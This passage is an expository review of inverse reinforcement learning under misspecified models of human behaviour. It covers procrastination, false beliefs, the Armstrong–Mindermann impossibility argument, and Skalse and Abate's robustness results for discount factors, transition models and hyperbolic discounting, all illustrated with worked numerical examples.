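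Their example of a mistaken action is a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in video might record the blow as a choice between hitting, ducking and doing nothing. One blow can then be evidence that the pilot likes hitting, rather than being indifferent, by a factor of up to 3, and five blows by a factor of up to 243. If the software treats the blow as a reflex, the factor is 1 however many blows it records. The video can't show which label is right because it doesn't show the mental processes behind the movement.

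Their example of mistaken information is someone who walks to a café that has already closed. Suppose ten people with the same tastes can stay at home, which is worth 0, or set out for the café, and eight set out. With β = 1, setting out must be worth log 4, or 1.39. A learner that assumes they all knew the café was closed attributes the whole 1.39 to the walk. In fact the walk is worth −1 and the drink they expected is worth 2.39. If everyone did know the café was closed, the learner would still predict that 80 per cent would set out, while the true figure would be about 27 per cent.

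The same problem arises when the expert knew something that is missing from the data. A doctor may respond to a patient's appearance, which the medical record does not mention, and so seem to choose a poor treatment. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information could plausibly explain the actions instead of an odd preference.

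Limited attention can have a similar effect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests standard IRL on simulated drivers with limited attention. The fitted model includes an unknown bonus for driving over patches of ice, so it can represent a driver who failed to notice the ice as one who likes driving over it.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because they may affect only a few of the observed actions. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone does a dull task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull tasks predicts 99 days correctly. If it gives the dull task a probability of 0.99 every day, its log-likelihood is −5.6. A model that includes the goal, but is slightly wrong about the details and gives each day's action a probability of only 0.94, has a log-likelihood of −6.2, so maximum likelihood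 selects the wrong explanation.

One objection is that the way a person works would reveal their goal, since someone studying for an exam reads different pages from someone who just likes reading. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but note that a model closer to the real mechanism does not always predict better. In language modelling, for example, simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

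In another simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The work carries a penalty of 1, and the learner has to infer the reward R for finishing. A rational agent would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting brings a small penalty and no benefit. Alice waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes she is optimal apart from random errors puts nearly all its probability on R being below 1, which would mean the paper isn't worth writing to her. When she does write it, the average estimate of R returns almost to its starting value, because the model now explains all her behaviour by a high error rate. A model that also allows for a bias towards immediate rewards never assigns a high probability to R being below 1.

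The first model's adjustable noise did not prevent the mistaken inference. Random errors would sometimes make Alice start early, but procrastination makes her delay every day, so each day looks like further evidence of the same preference.

### One policy, many planners

One remedy is to infer the expert's beliefs and biases along with the reward. In the fork example, this replaces the false certainty with ambiguity, because a low reward on the left and a false belief about the left explain the expert's right turns equally well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can reveal an agent's model of the world and treats this model, like the reward, as only partly identifiable.

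Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. They assume that a reward R and a planner p together produce behaviour, where a planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the policy π perfectly knows only that p(R) = π.

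If the planner could be anything, every reward fits every policy, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. The table shows three explanations of a driver who always turns right at the fork.

| Reward (r0, x, y) | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | Takes the action with the highest Q-value | Right |
| (−1, −2, −3) | Takes the action with the lowest Q-value | Right |
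| (0, 0, 0) | Turns right whatever the reward | Right |

Swapping the roads would make the first two drivers turn left and leave the third turning right. If the driver does turn left, that rules out the third driver's habit, but another fixed rule, "right on the old map, left on the new one", fits both observations. The first two drivers would turn the same way on every map. More environments therefore don't resolve this ambiguity, although they did resolve much of it when the observer knew the expert's planner.

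An observer who knows nothing about the reward cannot choose safely either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which says that for every policy there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. If the fork's rewards lie between −1 and 1, always going right can lose up to 18. Tossing a coin can lose up to 9, and no policy has a lower worst-case loss.

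When many explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. Their central claim, which they argue in three steps, is that preferring simple explanations does not favour the intended pair of planner and reward.

First, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, a short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both signs, giving a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else,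 with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward. The complexity of all three is within a small constant of that of the simplest pair that fits.

The last step is the claim that the intended pair is more complex. To describe a person's biases, it would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their own minds, so the policy alone does not determine these details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture with qualitative support, because formally defining a reasonable pair would nearly solve the problem.

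The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, but the conclusion can hold without it. Reversing the signs of both the intended planner and the intended reward gives a pair with almost the same complexity and exactly the same behaviour. Even if the intended pair were among the simplest, we still could not use simplicity to tell whether a person was pursuing a goal or failing to avoid it.

Two explanations of almost the same complexity can still differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit of program, ten extra bits change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. If describing an agent that seeks the worst outcome took ten more bits, the prior would favour the ordinary explanation. But the difference depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could make any chosen pair the simplest.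 Choosing a language because it favours rational agents would be another way of adding the missing assumption.

### Replies to the argument

The most common reply rejects the premise that the planner could be anything. The Boltzmann model fixes the planner completely, while other models, such as the one that allowed Alice a bias towards immediate rewards, permit a limited set of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply. They note that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observed behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and aim to find the smallest set that works.

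Most such models still assume that the person's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption for people who are still learning, whose early choices may be poor evidence of what they want.

Another reply tries to derive the planner from resource rationality, the principle that people make the best use of limited time and computation. Many apparent biases are then sensible shortcuts. This restricts the possible planners and challenges the conjecture that the intended pair must be complex, because one principle would replace a long list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the principle extremely difficult to apply. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they say is certainly false.

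A third approach uses information beyond the policy. If the observer knows the reward in some tasks, such as games with a score, it can infer the planner from the person's choices there and use it in tasks where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues tried learning planners from data in 2019 and, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties. It also requires the person to plan in the same way in both kinds of task, but someone may play chess carefully and drive from habit.

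The observer could also ask people what they want or study how they reach decisions. Evidence that a driver never compares the two roads would favour habit over the rational explanation in the table. But answers are also behaviour, and using them requires an assumption about how they relate to preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions. Such data are useful if the observer has good reason to trust some answers more than some actions, but the observer cannot get that reason from the policy alone.

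These replies show that the impossibility result does not rule out IRL in practice, because every practical method restricts the planner. They do not establish how accurate the restriction has to be.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of a harmless error. Let f be the assumed model and g the process that really turns rewards into policies. With unlimited data, a learner sees g(R\*) for the true reward R\* and returns some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R\*). Now sort all rewards into classes, P, whose members are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. The model f is P-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

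1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same class.
2. The assumed model f can produce every policy that g produces.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same class.
4. The models f and g are different.

The first condition guarantees that the learner ends up in the right class despite using the wrong model. The second ensures that the data are never impossible under that model. The third ensures that the learner would succeed if the model were right, and the last excludes the case where the model has no error.

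Skalse and Abate use two definitions of equivalent rewards. Two rewards are equivalent in the looser sense if they make the same policies optimal, and in the stricter sense if they also rank all other policies in the same order.

A wrong β passes both tests for a Boltzmann policy based on optimal Q-values because it only rescales the reward. However, Villin and colleagues note that the rescaled weights must stay within any limit the learner sets.

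The Boltzmann model also passes the looser test whenever the expert takes every action with positive probability and the best actions are the most probable in each state. Suppose that roads x, y and z are worth 2, 3 and 1 per step, and an expert takes y on 90 per cent of trips and each of the others on 5 per cent. A Boltzmann expert would take x more often than z, so a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model correctly infers that y is best but wrongly infers that x and z are equal. It will choose well while y is open, but if y closes it will have no reason to prefer x to z.

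The habit and the false belief at the fork fail even the looser test, because they make a worse action the most probable. Under the Boltzmann model, systematic errors are therefore a bigger problem than frequent ones. The learner still identifies the correct road if the expert takes the wrong one on 49 per cent of trips, but not if the expert does so on 51 per cent.

A model in which the expert is always optimal is not robust to any misspecification. It assumes that the observed actions are exactly the optimal ones, so any departure from this in the expert's behaviour leads to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. The maximum causal entropy model passes the stricter test only for errors in the weight on entropy, which correspond to errors in β. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a summary of the work for a wider audience,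 places the maximum causal entropy model's robustness between that of the other two models.

### The wrong discount factor or transition model

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose an expert can have a treat worth 1 now or a treat worth 2 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later treat is worth 0.70 now, so the expert usually takes the first. A learner that is given the value of the first treat but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the later treat is worth 0.77 instead of 2. It attributes the expert's impatience to a weaker liking for the later treat, and would choose the wrong one if both were available at once.

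In their first paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. They tested this in a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which replaces the classes with a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. A model is ε-robust if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5 in every environment where actions make a difference.

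Because of shaping, a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to an inferred reward that favours the wrong choice. Suppose a driver can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop on the way. The trip to the shop has reward a, and the trip home from there has reward b. The observer learns from the driver's choices that the detour is worth 1, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when the driver's is 0.9. Any rewards with a + 0.91b = 1 then fit, including a = −909 and b = 1,000. With the driver's real discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth −9, so they favour going straight home.

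An observer would need a reason to consider such extreme rewards. If a and b must lie between −10 and 10, the same error in the discount factor changes the value of the detour by at most 0.1 and leaves its sign correct. Skalse and Abate accept that limits on the reward may avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward satisfies those limits. Their theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that small errors usually cause large ones. The error also does not prevent imitation, because a Boltzmann learner that plans in the original environment with the same wrong discount factor still chooses the expert's most common actions.

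They proved the same result for a wrong transition model. In one of their examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of the three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

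The false belief at the fork is an error of this kind, because the expert plans with one map and the observer interprets the choices with another. Even a very small difference between the maps can mislead the observer. With the rewards (1, 3, 2), suppose the expert thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the left-hand road ends in a disaster worth −200 per step. The expert therefore values that road at 0.97 per step and usually goes right. An observer who leaves out the disaster infers that y is 1.03 higher than x, when it is really 1 lower. A learner that copies the expert loses 9 per trip if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, the expert's choice is right, but the observer has still misunderstood the reason for it.

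The follow-up paper also proves that no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small errors in the observed policy. The rewards (1, 0, 0.001) and (1, 0.001, 0) rank the two roads in opposite orders, but with β = 0.5 the probability of a right turn is 0.501 under the first and 0.499 under the second. A slight error in measuring these frequencies therefore reverses the conclusion about which road is better. The reversal matters little here, because choosing the wrong road loses only 0.009. The distance between rewards measures losses relative to the range of available values, so it can be large even when the losses are small.

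*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines these papers into a longer one, keeping the definition and the main results. It also describes experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Better psychological models therefore help in practice, although they are not guaranteed to reduce the error in the worst case.

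Villin and colleagues prove a more favourable result for an expert who behaves, in every environment, exactly as the model predicts for a single reward close to the true one. In that case, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from sampling error. This covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, but not one with a habit or false belief that no single nearby reward could explain across all the environments.

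### Discounting that changes over time

Exponential discounting may also be the wrong model. Many studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward after t steps by 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0.

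With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership seems worthwhile. Once the person has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

Someone who does not foresee the reversal buys the membership and goes home. Someone who foresees it never buys the membership, and someone who can commit to the original plan buys it and exercises. The same reward and discounting lead to three different behaviours. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and no mistakes can explain the first person's behaviour only by supposing that buying an unused membership is at least as good for them as not buying one.

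Using the correct discounting model instead of the exponential one does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, even unlimited observations of its behaviour generally do not reveal enough about the reward to identify the optimal policy.
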